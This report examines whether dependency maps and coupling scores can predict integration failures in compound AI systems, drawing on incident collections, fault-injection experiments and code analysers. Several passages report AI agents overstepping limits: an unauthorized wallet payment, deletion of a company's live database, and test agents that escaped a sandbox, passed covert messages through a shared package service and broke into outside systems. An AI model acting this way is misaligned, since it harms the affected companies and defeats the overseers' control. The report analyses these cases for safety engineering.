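# Measuring coupling in compound AI systems to anticipate integration failures

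## Compound AI systems and the idea of coupling

A compound AI system is a product built from several interacting parts, at least one of which is an AI model. The others may include more models, a store of documents, tools such as a calculator or a payment service, and ordinary code that passes work between parts. The product can fail even when every part works as its makers intended, because one part may pass another something it cannot use or should not trust. Engineers of aircraft engines, cars and large programs have faced this problem for decades. They map which parts depend on which and score how tightly the parts are coupled. The practical question is whether such a map can show where a system of several models and tools will fail before a company puts it to use.

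The most important failures here are unsafe ones, which cause or permit harm. A travel assistant that pays for the same flight three times has caused harm, while one that stops halfway through a booking has only left a task unfinished.

### What builders join together, and why

A retailer's help desk might use a small compound AI system with three parts, none of which could do the job alone. When a customer asks whether they can return an opened box, a retriever (a search program that finds relevant passages) pulls a few paragraphs from the returns policy, a language model writes an answer from them, and a checker searches the draft for promises that the retailer does not allow.

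An agent scaffold is the code, prompts, memory and tools around a model that let it act over many steps. In a coding agent, for example, the model only produces text. The scaffold gives it a bug report, runs the commands it writes, runs the program's tests, adds the results to its next prompt, and repeats the cycle until the tests pass or the budget runs out. A model in its scaffold is also a compound system, but a more complicated one because the order of the steps isn't fixed in advance.

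Matei Zaharia and colleagues at the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research lab made an early case for compound AI systems in a 2024 blog post. According to IBM's *What are compound AI systems?*, they proposed that combining language models, retrieval systems, agents and external tools, each optimized for a specific task, might produce better results. A survey by Chen, Ye and Wang (2025), *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence*, describes builders adding components to make up for a lone model's weaknesses, such as in memory, keeping up with current facts and handling images as well as text. *AI System to Model Innovation*, from CSET, Georgetown University's technology policy centre, notes that a system may combine several calls to the same model, insert context or give the model tools, and that this can produce entirely new abilities as well as improve performance on existing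 tasks.

Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola (2026), in *Beyond Monolithic Models*, describe how frameworks such as LangChain and DSPy break an application into separate steps of prompting, retrieval and tool use, and let developers inspect what passes between them. But they point out that the rules about what one step may pass to the next are typically buried in prompt templates and improvised checks. A developer can therefore see the steps and still have no reliable list of the assumptions built into each one about the others.

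A component is any part that the map treats as one unit, such as a model, prompt, retriever, tool, memory store, or checker. Component A depends on component B if B's output or state can change what A does. This includes dependencies that may have no effect for months. Coupling is how much, and through how many paths, components depend on one another. Modularity is the degree to which those dependencies fall within groups of components rather than between them.

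### The design structure matrix

A diagram of boxes and arrows is easy to read with three components but hard to follow with thirty. Engineers often use a design structure matrix instead, a square table that lists the same components in the same order down the side and across the top. From here on, a mark in row A, column B means that A depends on B. The table below shows the help desk, with the language model listed as "Writer".

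| | Retriever | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retriever** | – | | |
| **Writer** | X | – | |
| **Checker** | | X | – |

The writer depends on the retriever, and the checker depends on the writer, a pattern called serial dependence. Dependencies run opposite to the flow of data, since text passes from the retriever to the writer. A component's row shows everything it directly relies on, and its column shows everything that a change to it could directly disturb.

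The cell under "Retriever" in the checker's row is blank because the checker never reads the retrieved passages and so has no direct dependency on the retriever. It still depends on the retriever indirectly, because if the retriever fetches last year's policy, the writer will produce a different draft for it to check. Most of the scores that engineers compute from these tables, such as propagation cost, count both direct and indirect dependencies.

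Now suppose that the checker stops merely blocking bad drafts and returns them to the writer with a comment. One more mark goes in.

| | Retriever | Writer | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Retriever** | – | | |
| **Writer** | X | – | X |
| **Checker** | | X | – |

The writer and the checker now depend on each other, which makes this a cyclic dependence. Each comment shapes the next draft, which shapes the next comment, so testing either component alone will miss behaviour that only the pair produces. The new mark sits above the diagonal. The *Design Structure Matrices Tutorial* explains that a mark there represents feedback from a later step to an earlier one. Reordering the components can move a feedback mark below the diagonal if it belongs to a simple chain, but a cycle will leave at least one mark above the diagonal in any order.

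Engineers call components independent, or parallel, when none of them uses another's output. If the retailer ran a translator, a spam filter and a spelling corrector this way, every cell off the diagonal of the matrix would be blank.

The tutorial uses "coupled" more narrowly than this report does, only for components that depend on each other in both directions. Authors also disagree about how to orient the table. Baldwin, MacCormack and Rusnak (2014), in *Hidden Structure*, a study of the architecture of large programs, place their marks by the rule given above. *Introduction to DSM*, a guide to the method, puts a component's inputs in its column and warns that both conventions are common. The two versions hold the same information, flipped about the diagonal, but a reader who applies the wrong rule will mistake a component that depends on all the others for one that all the others depend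 on.

A single mark can matter a great deal. Suppose the help desk's developers let the checker read the retrieved passages so that it can compare the draft against the policy. This is mostly an improvement, but it also puts a mark in the blank cell. If the retriever now fetches last year's policy, the writer quotes it accurately, the checker approves the draft because it matches the passage, and the customer gets a wrong answer.

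### Simon, Steward, Baldwin and Clark

The idea behind the table is older than the software it describes. Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) called a system nearly decomposable when the interactions among its subsystems are weak but not negligible. His example was a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by flimsy partitions. The cubicles in a room reach the same temperature within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. After those first hours, one thermometer per room is enough to track temperatures throughout the building. If a product is nearly decomposable, its testers can study each module more or less alone and monitor only a summary of its interactions with other modules.

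Design decisions often depend on one another in circuits, so they cannot be fully separated into independent parts. *The design structure system* (Steward, 1981) offers techniques for planning around these circuits, including how to choose where to use an estimate so that work can start.

Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark argued that designers deliberately create modularity by putting "design rules" in a few visible modules, as summarized in *The Option Value of Modularity in Design*. Everyone must obey these rules, so that decisions inside the remaining, hidden modules do not affect anyone else's. Baldwin and Clark (2006) write in *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* that modularity is meant to make complexity manageable, allow parallel work and accommodate an uncertain future. Baldwin has since extended the argument to AI, describing AI agents as modules on the podcast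 The Innovation Show. Baldwin argued there that companies wanting to orchestrate agents must finally map the tasks and transfers in their own workflows, as design structure matrices do.

### Why machine learning strains the idea

All of this assumes that somebody can find the dependencies and that most of the cells are blank. Machine learning casts doubt on both assumptions. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Google engineers Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), gives the standard statement of the problem and names it the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything."

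Their reasoning starts with a single model that makes predictions from n input signals, x₁ to xₙ. If the distribution of values in x₁ shifts, the weights that the model gives to the other n − 1 signals may all change the next time it is trained. Adding or removing a signal can have the same effect, as can changing the learning settings, the data sampling method, or a threshold. Engineers can't isolate the inputs from one another as they would isolate functions in a conventional program, because the model is used to combine those inputs.

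Entanglement then spreads from one model to the next. Sculley and colleagues describe teams that need a slightly different version of an existing model and train a small correction on top of it, then another on top of that. After a few rounds, the team can reach a deadlock in which making any one model more accurate makes the whole system worse. Fixing an upstream flaw can also harm a downstream model that has adapted to it. For example, if a model has learned to compensate for a badly calibrated signal, an engineer who corrects the calibration without warning breaks the model.

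Some of the dependencies are also very hard to see. Compilers and linkers can list the dependencies in code, but tools that do so for data were far less common when Sculley and colleagues wrote. They describe "undeclared consumers", programs that read a model's output from a log or a shared file without the model owners' knowledge. They also describe feedback loops that run through the outside world. For example, one system may pick the products on a web page while another picks the reviews. A change to either system affects what visitors click, and both systems learn from the clicks. No code connects the two, so an engineer who drew the map from the code alone would leave both cells blank.

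Schuler and colleagues apply the principle directly to products built from language models, though their argument is about architecture and has no experiment behind it. The problem may be milder in these products, because many compound systems call a finished model that does not learn from the product around it, so a new retriever leaves the model's weights unchanged. But the model receives all its input as one stretch of text, and changing one passage can alter how it interprets an instruction elsewhere. The components are then entangled through the prompt instead of through training, and whether that entanglement is weaker has to be measured for each system.

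If changing anything really did change everything, a map of the connections would not be worth drawing, because every cell would be marked and the table could not be used to distinguish risky connections from harmless ones. Simon saw that very few of all conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, but observed that such systems are common in nature. CACE is best read as a warning drawn from experience, since Sculley and colleagues do not report how often a change in one place did harm in another, and their main concern was the cost of upkeep. They did suggest questions that a team should ask of its own system, including "What is the transitive closure of all data dependencies?" The transitive closure is the full set of direct and indirect links, which engineers also compute from a design structure matrix.

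### Describing, correlating, predicting

People who recommend coupling measures tend to slide between three different claims, and the evidence for one is easily taken as evidence for another.

The most modest claim is that coupling describes a system's structure, whether or not the system ever fails. Baldwin and colleagues show this with two large programs, an early version of the Mozilla browser suite and a commercial product. The two score similarly on a standard measure of coupling, at 5.39 and 4.86. But when the researchers traced indirect dependencies and rearranged the dependency tables, they found that the structures differed considerably. In the Mozilla program, a third of all files belonged to a single cyclic group, in which every file depends directly or indirectly on every other.

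A stronger claim is that coupling correlates with past failures. Baldwin and colleagues cite work by Wilkie and Kitchenham (2000) and by Sosa and colleagues (2013) that associates higher coupling with more frequent changes and more defects. Coupling might cause the defects, or it might only be correlated with their cause. Programmers who change a file often have more chances to break it, and a big file is likely to have both more connections and more bugs because it contains more code.

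To help someone decide whether to release a product, a coupling score has to predict new failures. Researchers can support that claim by fixing the score before they know the outcomes, testing it on systems they did not use to develop it, and showing that it beats a simpler measure. For an AI agent, the obvious baseline is run size, such as the number of steps and tool calls. Longer runs have more chances for error and also record more dependencies, so a coupling score could appear to predict failure when it only measures length indirectly. Even a score that beats this baseline might show that a system is likely to fail without showing developers where.

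## What counts as an integration failure, and what incident records show

To test whether a coupling score predicts integration failures, researchers have to define what counts as one before they see the results. Nearly every failure in a compound AI system involves more than one component in some way, so someone who works backwards from a bad outcome will usually find a few connections to blame, whether or not those connections mattered much.

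### Testing for an integration failure

A workable test for an integration failure is whether each component met its own specification while the system as a whole did not. An investigator can compare each component's outputs with its specification, given the inputs it actually received, and then compare the final result with what the product was supposed to do.

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose search index failed this way. Many retrievers convert each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and look for the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the user's question. A scheduled job rebuilt the company's index with a different embedding model, but the encoder for questions still used the old one. The mean similarity between questions and passages fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The retriever kept returning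 the usual number of passages, most of them no longer relevant, and the language model kept writing fluent answers from them. This went on for nine days, until a user complained.

Each component did its job in the narrow sense. The system failed because it depended on the index and the question encoder using the same embedding model, and neither component was responsible for checking that they did.

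Whether this counts as an integration failure depends on how narrowly the retriever's specification is understood. The retriever met its specification if that was to return the ten closest passages. If it was to return passages relevant to the question, the retriever failed, and the same nine days count as a component failure. Specifications therefore have to be written before the incident, or an investigator can reach either verdict by choosing the wording afterwards. If a team's specifications require very little, almost all of its failures will count as integration failures, because its components can rarely violate them. This is a problem for language models, whose only specification may be a prompt.

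Many incidents start with an ordinary fault and then grow. In eight of ten timeout incidents that Paul and Nandy examined, one slow tool cut the throughput of the whole system by 60 to 80% within minutes. The orchestrator, the code that decides which component runs next, held each waiting request open, which used up memory and blocked other requests. A tool that misses its time limit has failed its own specification. But if the orchestrator was designed to wait, the system-wide slowdown is an integration failure. It is best to apply the test twice in such cases, once to the initial fault and once to its spread.

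*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) distinguishes between interactions that create new failures and interactions that make familiar ones more or less common. New failures are fairly easy to recognize with the test above, but a higher rate of an old failure is harder to spot because each case looks like a mistake by one agent. Detecting the increase requires having measured how often the agent errs when working alone. This is one reason to test the whole system as well as its parts. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) also recommends doing so, because accidents can arise even when every component works as designed.

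### Testing for an unsafe failure

A failure should count as unsafe only if an investigator can name who was harmed and how, or which safeguard let a harmful action through. An unauthorized payment, for example, is unsafe even if it completes the system's task. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), published in Fortune, describes such a case from June 2026, in which an OpenAI model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorized payment from it to complete a task.

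The two tests overlap only in part, as these examples show. The wallet case is real and the others are invented.

| | Task done badly, no harm | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **One component fails** | A model adds up an invoice wrongly and a clerk corrects it | A model spends money from a wallet it was not given |
| **Integration failure** | Mismatched encoders spoil a search of old recipes | Mismatched encoders spoil a nurse's search for drug doses |

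The bottom row illustrates why unsafe failures are hard to predict from structure alone. The two search products could have identical dependency maps and coupling scores. They differ in what people do with the answers, so a safety team has to add that information to the map.

### A collection of 150 incidents

Paul and Nandy's collection is the most direct evidence so far of how compound AI systems fail in use. They gathered 97 incidents from the public post-mortems and issue trackers of 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, and 53 anonymized reports from companies. Each incident had to involve at least two interacting AI components, have a documented root cause, and have either visibly affected users or triggered an alert to the on-call engineer.

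Two researchers coded the incidents independently and merged their codes into 23 failure modes. Their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce), but only after two rounds of reconciling their differences. They sorted the modes into five categories by where the failure began.

| Category | Incidents | Share | Two most common modes |
|---|---|---|---|
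| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% | Outdated or mismatched index (10.7%); questions that have drifted away from the documents (7.3%) |
| Generation | 31 | 20.7% | Invented content after irrelevant passages (8.0%); broken output format (5.3%) |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% | Spreading timeouts (6.7%); changed data formats (5.3%) |
| Orchestration | 28 | 18.7% | Endless retries or loops (6.0%); agents starved of resources under load (5.3%) |
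| Integration | 24 | 16.0% | Data type errors (5.3%); text-encoding mismatches (4.7%) |

Paul and Nandy use "integration" mainly for problems with the form of the data that components exchange, and they classify the mismatched encoders under retrieval, so the last row is not the share of integration failures as defined above. They do not report in how many of the 150 cases every component met its specification, and the true share could be much larger than 16%.

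They also did not sort the incidents by harm. Three of their modes concern security: planted text that corrupts the retrieved context, manipulated context that gets past a model's safety rules, and tools that give an agent more permissions than it should have. Each accounts for 4.0% of incidents, for a total of 12%. That total is not an estimate of the share of incidents that were unsafe, because some of these incidents may have hurt nobody, while a failure outside these modes, such as a stale index in a hospital, could hurt many people.

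The most important finding for prediction is that in 51% of incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed every health check. Teams took a mean of 4.2 days to detect these failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, reports similar evidence from laboratory tests, in which failed runs often finished without any error signal.

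The true share of silent failures is probably higher than 51%. In 22% of incidents, the output had a valid format but the wrong meaning, and health checks missed this too. By Paul and Nandy's definitions, these incidents should also count as silent. But Paul and Nandy report that only 11% of incidents showed more than one pattern, so at least half of the 22% cannot also have been labelled silent. Counting them would raise the silent share to at least 62%. The collection also excludes silent failures that nobody noticed. A team that tested a coupling score only against crashes and error messages would therefore leave out most failures.

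Paul and Nandy also found that in 34% of incidents a failure in one component grew as it passed through others. We would expect this if dependencies carry failures, and it is the best reason in the collection to map those dependencies. They add that retrieval failures had a "2.3x multiplier" on later generation errors, but they don't explain what they compared to get that figure. Measuring properly how failures spread requires controlled experiments.

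### Breaking a test system on purpose

For their own experiments, Paul and Nandy built a system with six components: a router for incoming questions, a retriever, a reranker that reorders the passages, a language model, a tool runner with four tools, and an orchestrator. They then designed 23 faults, one for each failure mode, such as secretly swapping the embedding model or making a tool gradually slower. They ran each scenario 100 times with each protective measure they tested and 100 times without it.

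A circuit breaker had the largest effect on how far faults spread. The breaker cuts off a component after five failures in 30 seconds and gives a prepared fallback response to the components that rely on it. This reduced the mean number of components that a failure reached from 3.8 to 0.4. Isolation, which gives each component its own memory, connections and usage limits, reduced the share of simultaneous requests affected from 78% to 28%. Typed interfaces, which reject data that does not match a declared format, eliminated 92% of failures in the integration category. Checks on the quality of output between components caught 73% of silent degradation.

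These numbers support the idea that connections matter, since the same faults did far less damage once the researchers changed how the components were joined. They are weaker evidence of how much a company would gain, because the same two people chose the faults and the defences, and some of the success was nearly guaranteed. An interface that rejects badly formed data will stop faults that consist of badly formed data. That interface alone would not stop the mismatched encoders, because an embedding from the wrong model is still a list of numbers.

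Paul and Nandy report that systems with three or more of the measures recovered in a mean of 8.4 minutes, against 28.7 minutes for systems with only unstructured monitoring, a 71% reduction. They also acknowledge that this baseline is naive. Many teams already make a program wait longer before each retry, and a comparison with those teams might have shown a much smaller gain. Paul and Nandy tested only one architecture, outside live use, and warn that products with 20 or more components may fail in ways that theirs could not.

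The experiment did not test whether a coupling measure predicts how far faults spread. The researchers recorded how far each fault travelled, and a six-component system is small enough to map in an afternoon. They would only have needed to count the components that depend on each faulty one, directly or indirectly, and check whether faults in components with more dependents travelled further.

### Failures between agents

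The best-known study of failure in multi-agent systems, *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025), is based on traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did during a run. The first version covered five open-source frameworks and 150 tasks, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a review of the field. A later version covers 1,642 traces from seven frameworks, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports. Both versions list 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in system design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the finished work.

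Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring what another agent said or withholding information it needed, makes up roughly a third of the failures. That isn't the same as the share of integration failures. An agent that ignores another agent's message may be violating its own instructions, in which case it is a faulty component. Badly divided roles can ruin a run in which every agent does exactly what its prompt requires, but Cemri and colleagues would count that under design.

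The figure is also less certain than it looks. The study's often-cited agreement between human coders, a kappa of 0.88, comes from three people labelling 15 traces, while a language model labelled the large collection. When *MAESTRO* gave three additional models the same final responses and correct answers, the models disagreed about the detailed causes of failure. A third is therefore a reasonable rough estimate, but a difference of a few points between two systems would mean very little.

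Cemri and colleagues also tried clearer role definitions and better orchestration, but these were not enough to solve the problem, which suggests that at least some of these failures don't come from careless prompts. They defined failure as not achieving the intended task, so their data cannot show how often agents caused harm.

### Two unsafe incidents from 2026

In late April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, misinterpreted a routine task and deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental businesses. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in its AI incident monitor, records a 30-hour outage that harmed the company and its customers, so the failure was clearly unsafe.

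The agent made the first mistake, but the way PocketOS and its cloud provider, Railway, had connected their systems made the damage much worse. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy used for testing changes, but had access to a token whose broad permissions also covered the live system. A single call to Railway's API could delete a storage volume without confirmation, and the backups were on the same volume as the live data. PocketOS's founder emphasized these arrangements more than the model's decision.

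A dependency map could have shown the path if it had included everything the token allowed. The live database depended on the agent because the agent could change it. The database and its backups also both depended on one volume, which exposed them to a common-cause failure. A map of only the agent's intended work would have linked the agent to the staging copy and omitted the live database.

Even a complete map would have missed the difference between a recoverable mistake and a disaster unless it noted which actions could be undone. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway's dashboard delayed deletions by 48 hours so that people could change their minds, while its programming interface deleted immediately. A plain map would mark both routes the same way. Abdelwahab explained on Railway's blog that the company had built most of its protections into the surfaces that people click through, whereas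 agents tend to use the programming interface. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface.

The other, larger case occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity tests escaped the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that many of the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another, but they all shared a service for installing software packages. Agents found that they could leave files there for other agents to read, and used it as a message board. They also exploited the service's own internet connection, which it used to download packages, to reach the internet themselves.

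Here is a simplified design structure matrix of that arrangement.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Package service | Outside systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | – | | X | |
| **Agent B** | | – | X | |
| **Package service** | X | X | – | X |
| **Outside systems** | | | X | – |

The cells between the two agents are blank, as OpenAI intended. But agent A depends on the package service, which depends on agent B, so the agents are indirectly connected. Outside systems also depend on both agents through the service. Computing indirect dependencies from this table would have shown that the agents were not isolated.

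The hard part would have been drawing the map correctly beforehand. OpenAI had tested this sandbox and trusted it. Someone who assumed that agents only read from the service would have left the map's first two cells blank, and so missed the path from one agent to the other. The agents also combined several previously unknown security flaws, which no map could have listed. At most, the person drawing the map could have assumed that any service the agents could reach might be misused.

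The map also doesn't show what the agents were inclined to do. OpenAI later found that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same evaluation could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's production scaffold and system prompt. Such changes can greatly affect the danger, even though they might barely change a count of connections. By the test above, the incident was only partly an integration failure, since the models overstepped their tasks and the package service itself had flaws.

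Knowing about a path may not be enough either. In late May, one OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board and also saw forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a security incident on July 5 did not understand how significant this was. OpenAI rebuilt the service and restarted the tests, and within days the agents had a new message board.

### What such records can support

These two stories don't show that tightly coupled systems are dangerous, and neither would more stories like them, because the records don't count the systems that didn't fail. Suppose that 80% of the products in Paul and Nandy's collection were tightly coupled. That would be alarming only if tight coupling were less common among all compound AI systems, at 30% for example. Paul and Nandy also excluded failures with only one AI component, so their collection can't show whether adding components makes a product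 less reliable.

The incidents in a collection depend heavily on who publishes reports and where researchers look. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public sources. Anthropic's reports on its own models supplied 21 of these and an OpenAI blog post supplied three, so the counts don't show whose agents misbehave more often. METR adds that many of the public accounts are too brief to interpret easily. Paul and Nandy cite other studies, including one that traced 60% of 156 serious incidents in services that run AI models to the software that runs the model. Another, of 998 bug reports from two agent frameworks, mostly found misused programming interfaces and outdated documentation.

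Delays in discovering and reporting incidents also distort the counts. By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, most of them from May or June. Forlini reports that OpenAI had learned of three of the latest four only in August or September. A researcher counting incidents in July would have found far fewer from the spring than had actually occurred.

Requiring a documented root cause probably introduces a bias that matters especially for coupling. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, points out that a local error can pass through several rounds of interaction, which can obscure its origin. If so, failures whose original error passed through the most rounds are the least likely to have a known cause, and collections like Paul and Nandy's will contain too few of them.

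Finally, none of these sources gives a coupling score for any incident. Researchers could try to add scores afterwards, but they would already know what had gone wrong, so they would probably include the shared storage volume or the package service in their maps. A fair test would need maps made before the failures, including maps of similar systems that did not fail. Researchers would also have to watch each system for weeks before counting it as one that had not failed, because silent failures took a mean of 4.2 days to be discovered, and that figure covers only those that somebody eventually noticed.

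## Mapping the dependencies in a pipeline or agent scaffold

Drawing a dependency map takes six steps. Analysts set a boundary around the system, decide how finely to divide it, list the components, list the links between them, note the evidence for each link, and ask the system's builders to check the map.

An invented hospital referral assistant with seven components serves as an example. When a family doctor writes to the hospital about a patient, the assistant files a referral with the right clinic.

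| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| **Router** | Reads the doctor's letter and picks a specialty, such as cardiology |
| **Retriever** | Finds the hospital's referral rules for that specialty |
| **Memory** | Stores the results of lookups |
| **Planner** | A language model that requests lookups and drafts the referral |
| **Tool executor** | Code that runs the lookups, such as clinic waiting times |
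| **Checker** | A language model that approves or rejects the draft |
| **Record writer** | Code that saves an approved draft to the patient's record |

### Boundary and grain

The boundary separates the components that get a row in the matrix from everything else. Here the doctor, the clinics' booking system and the patient's record stay outside, since the assistant's builders can't redesign them. But two components that use the same outside system may affect each other through it, as the agents in OpenAI's tests did through the package service. The mappers should list every outside system that more than one component can reach, and bring inside the boundary any that could let one component affect another.

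The grain of a dependency map is how much goes into a single component, and it is hardest to choose for prompts. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, points out that changes to prompts, models or interfaces can alter behaviour that a team has already accepted. That is a reason to give each prompt its own row in the table. But if only one model uses a prompt and the same people maintain both, a separate row adds very little information. A reasonable rule is to list a prompt, model or configuration file separately if several components use it or a different team can change it.

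The people mapping the referral assistant don't know of any prompts or models shared between components, so they count each model and its prompt as part of the component that uses them. They need to use the same level of detail when they compare two versions of the assistant, because splitting the tool executor into five separate tools would change most coupling scores even if the product stayed the same.

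### Six types of link

Most people who draw a system from memory draw the data that passes between its parts. They can find the other links by asking six questions about each pair of components, A and B.

| Type of link | Question |
|---|---|
| **Data** | Does A read B's output? |
| **Control** | Can B decide whether or when A runs? |
| **Shared state** | Does A read something that B may have changed earlier, such as a file? |
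| **Permissions** | Could B alter A, or A's data, with the access it has? |
| **Shared model** | Do A and B run on the same underlying model? |
| **Shared resources** | Do A and B use the same server, storage or usage limit? |

If A depends on B through data, control, shared state or permissions, a mark goes in A's row under B. When A and B share a model or resource, they both depend on it, so it should get its own row and column, as the package service did. With a usage limit, the dependency runs both ways, because one component can use up the limit and leave nothing for the others.

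The mappers note their evidence beside each mark, such as a line of code, a recorded run or a builder's statement. Zhao (2026), in *GRADE*, a study of agent runs, similarly grades links as observed, declared or inferred. Blank cells need evidence too. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, tells authors to identify unknown information explicitly. Mappers could do this by putting a question mark in any cell nobody has checked, so that a blank always means somebody checked and found nothing.

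The builders then check the map. Seven components give 42 cells off the diagonal, few enough to discuss one at a time. Thirty components give 870, so it makes sense to start with the cells that join different teams' work. Asking builders "Could this ever change what your component does?" is closer to the definition of a dependency than asking "What does your component use?", which encourages them to describe how it normally runs.

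### The matrix, and a link that the wiring omits

Here is the result for the referral assistant. As before, a mark in row A, column B means that A depends on B.

| | Router | Retriever | Memory | Planner | Tool executor | Checker | Record writer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Router** | – | | | | | | |
| **Retriever** | X | – | | | | | |
| **Memory** | | | – | | X | | |
| **Planner** | X | X | X | – | | | |
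| **Tool executor** | | | | X | – | | |
| **Checker** | | | | X | | – | |
| **Record writer** | | | | | | X | – |

Only one of the eight marks is above the diagonal. It belongs to a loop in which the planner requests a lookup, the tool executor runs it, memory stores the result, and the planner reads the result before choosing the next step. The checker's row has one mark because the checker reads the planner's draft but not the doctor's letter or the referral rules.

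Suppose the planner and the checker on this map run on the same base model, with different prompts. The checker would then be less of a second opinion than it appears on the map. If the model wrongly takes a certain test result to be normal, a common-cause failure could follow, in which the planner labels an urgent case routine and the checker approves it for the same reason.

The wiring doesn't show this link, because the planner and the checker don't pass anything to each other through the base model, and each may name it in a separate settings file. Under the rule about grain, the base model should become an eighth component, with marks in its column for the planner and the checker. The seven-component table is still worth keeping, to see how much any score changes when the shared model is added.

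### Extracting links from code

Drawing a map by hand is practical for seven components, but larger systems need software that reads the code and lists the links. Ordinary code analysis works poorly on agents because frameworks give special meanings to ordinary-looking code. For instance, a general-purpose analyzer treats the list of tools an agent may use as an ordinary function argument.

*AGENTFLOW* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes an analyser of the same name that recognizes 143 such constructs in five Python frameworks, including LangChain and CrewAI. The analyser traces each name in the code back to its definition, then works out the links within each agent, and then those between agents. It sorts what it finds into six types of node: agents, prompts, models, capabilities (such as tools and packaged skills), memory, and control policies (such as a requirement for human approval).

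The links go into three graphs that share these nodes. Wang and colleagues illustrate them with a small program in which a research agent can search the web and hand work to an operations agent, which can send email if a person approves.

| Graph | What it connects | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| **Component binding** | Agents with their prompts, models, tools and memory, and policies with what they guard | Operations agent and email tool |
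| **Control flow** | Agents with the tools they can call and the agents they can hand work to | Research agent → operations agent → approval → email tool |
| **Data flow** | Sources and destinations of information, including messages, tool results and memory | Research agent → operations agent |

The arrows point in the direction the work moves, so anyone filling in the matrix has to reverse them to show dependencies. An arrow from the research agent to the operations agent becomes a mark in the operations agent's row, because the operations agent depends on the research agent. If one agent writes to a memory store and another reads from it, AgentFlow draws a path from the first agent through the store to the second, even if the agents never exchange a message. It also records both what an agent sends to a tool and what the tool returns, so an ordinary tool call counts as a dependency in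 both directions.

AgentFlow over-approximates by design. No one can tell from the code whether a model will send an email in a given run, so the analyser includes every link that the program and its framework permit. This is the right choice for finding dangerous paths, since a path taken once in a thousand runs may be the one that does harm. But the analysis doesn't distinguish links in constant use from links that no run has ever used.

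Wang and colleagues ran the analyser on 5,399 agent programs from GitHub. The analysis took a median of 14 seconds per program, and less than three minutes for 95% of them. They also compared the analyser with two existing tools on a sample of 60 programs.

| Tool | Programs analysed | Median nodes | Median links |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AgentFlow** | 59 | 17 | 28 |
| **Agent-Wiz** | 60 | 4 | 0 |
| **Agentic Radar** | 31 | 2.5 | 2 |

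This table counts what each tool recovered and doesn't measure accuracy. An analyser that includes every possible link will find more of them, and Wang and colleagues report no error rate for the links. The counts also depend heavily on how finely each graph is divided into nodes. The median graph had 17 nodes in this sample but 208 across the full collection, probably in large part because the researchers had merged the sample's nodes into broad categories to compare the tools.

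The best evidence of AgentFlow's accuracy is indirect and comes from a search for security risks. It flagged 238 of the 5,399 programs because text from a prompt could reach a sensitive tool, such as one that sends messages or runs commands. Two of the researchers checked 100 reports and judged 73 correct. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, the path was real but the tool at the end was less dangerous than AgentFlow had assumed, for example because it could only read a database. So 98 of the 100 reports followed a valid path, which suggests that AgentFlow rarely reports prompt-to-tool links that don't exist. But it does miss some, and the researchers found nine overlooked risks among 100 agents that had powerful tools but no report, mostly where developers had written their own wrappers or attached tools while the program was running.

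AgentFlow doesn't cover finished agent products such as Claude Code or agents built in low-code services such as Dify. It analyzes only Python, works less well on custom orchestration, and doesn't examine the code inside each tool. If the hospital's developers had connected their seven components in plain Python without a framework, AgentFlow might have found very little.

A second analyser shows that code is less informative about some dependencies than others. Cui (2026), in *Beyond Predefined Sinks*, searched 67 agent code repositories for sensitive operations, such as writing files or controlling a browser, and traced each one backwards to see whether an agent's input could influence it. The tool found evidence that it could for 41% of 23,866 operations. The figure was 84% for writing files, but 11% for calls to external tools and 2% for browser control.

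Some of the other 59% aren't misses, because those operations don't depend on anything an agent supplies. Cui gives the example of a command that an agent seems to control until a later line replaces its input with a fixed value. Still, the gap between file writes and browser control is so large that a blank cell next to a browser tool deserves much less trust than one next to a file. Cui names several causes of incomplete evidence, including tools that a program registers as it runs and access rights set only at deployment. The analyser recovered no explicit evidence about permissions for any operation. A map drawn from code alone could therefore easily omit a link like the one between PocketOS's agent and its live database.

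### What traces and logs add

Traces can fill some of these gaps because they record what a system did, including its use of tools it acquired along the way. Ge and colleagues describe how tracing helped the team behind Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent sends several others to search in parallel. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find. The team couldn't tell whether the cause was poor queries, poor choice of sources or failing tools until it added tracing to the live system.

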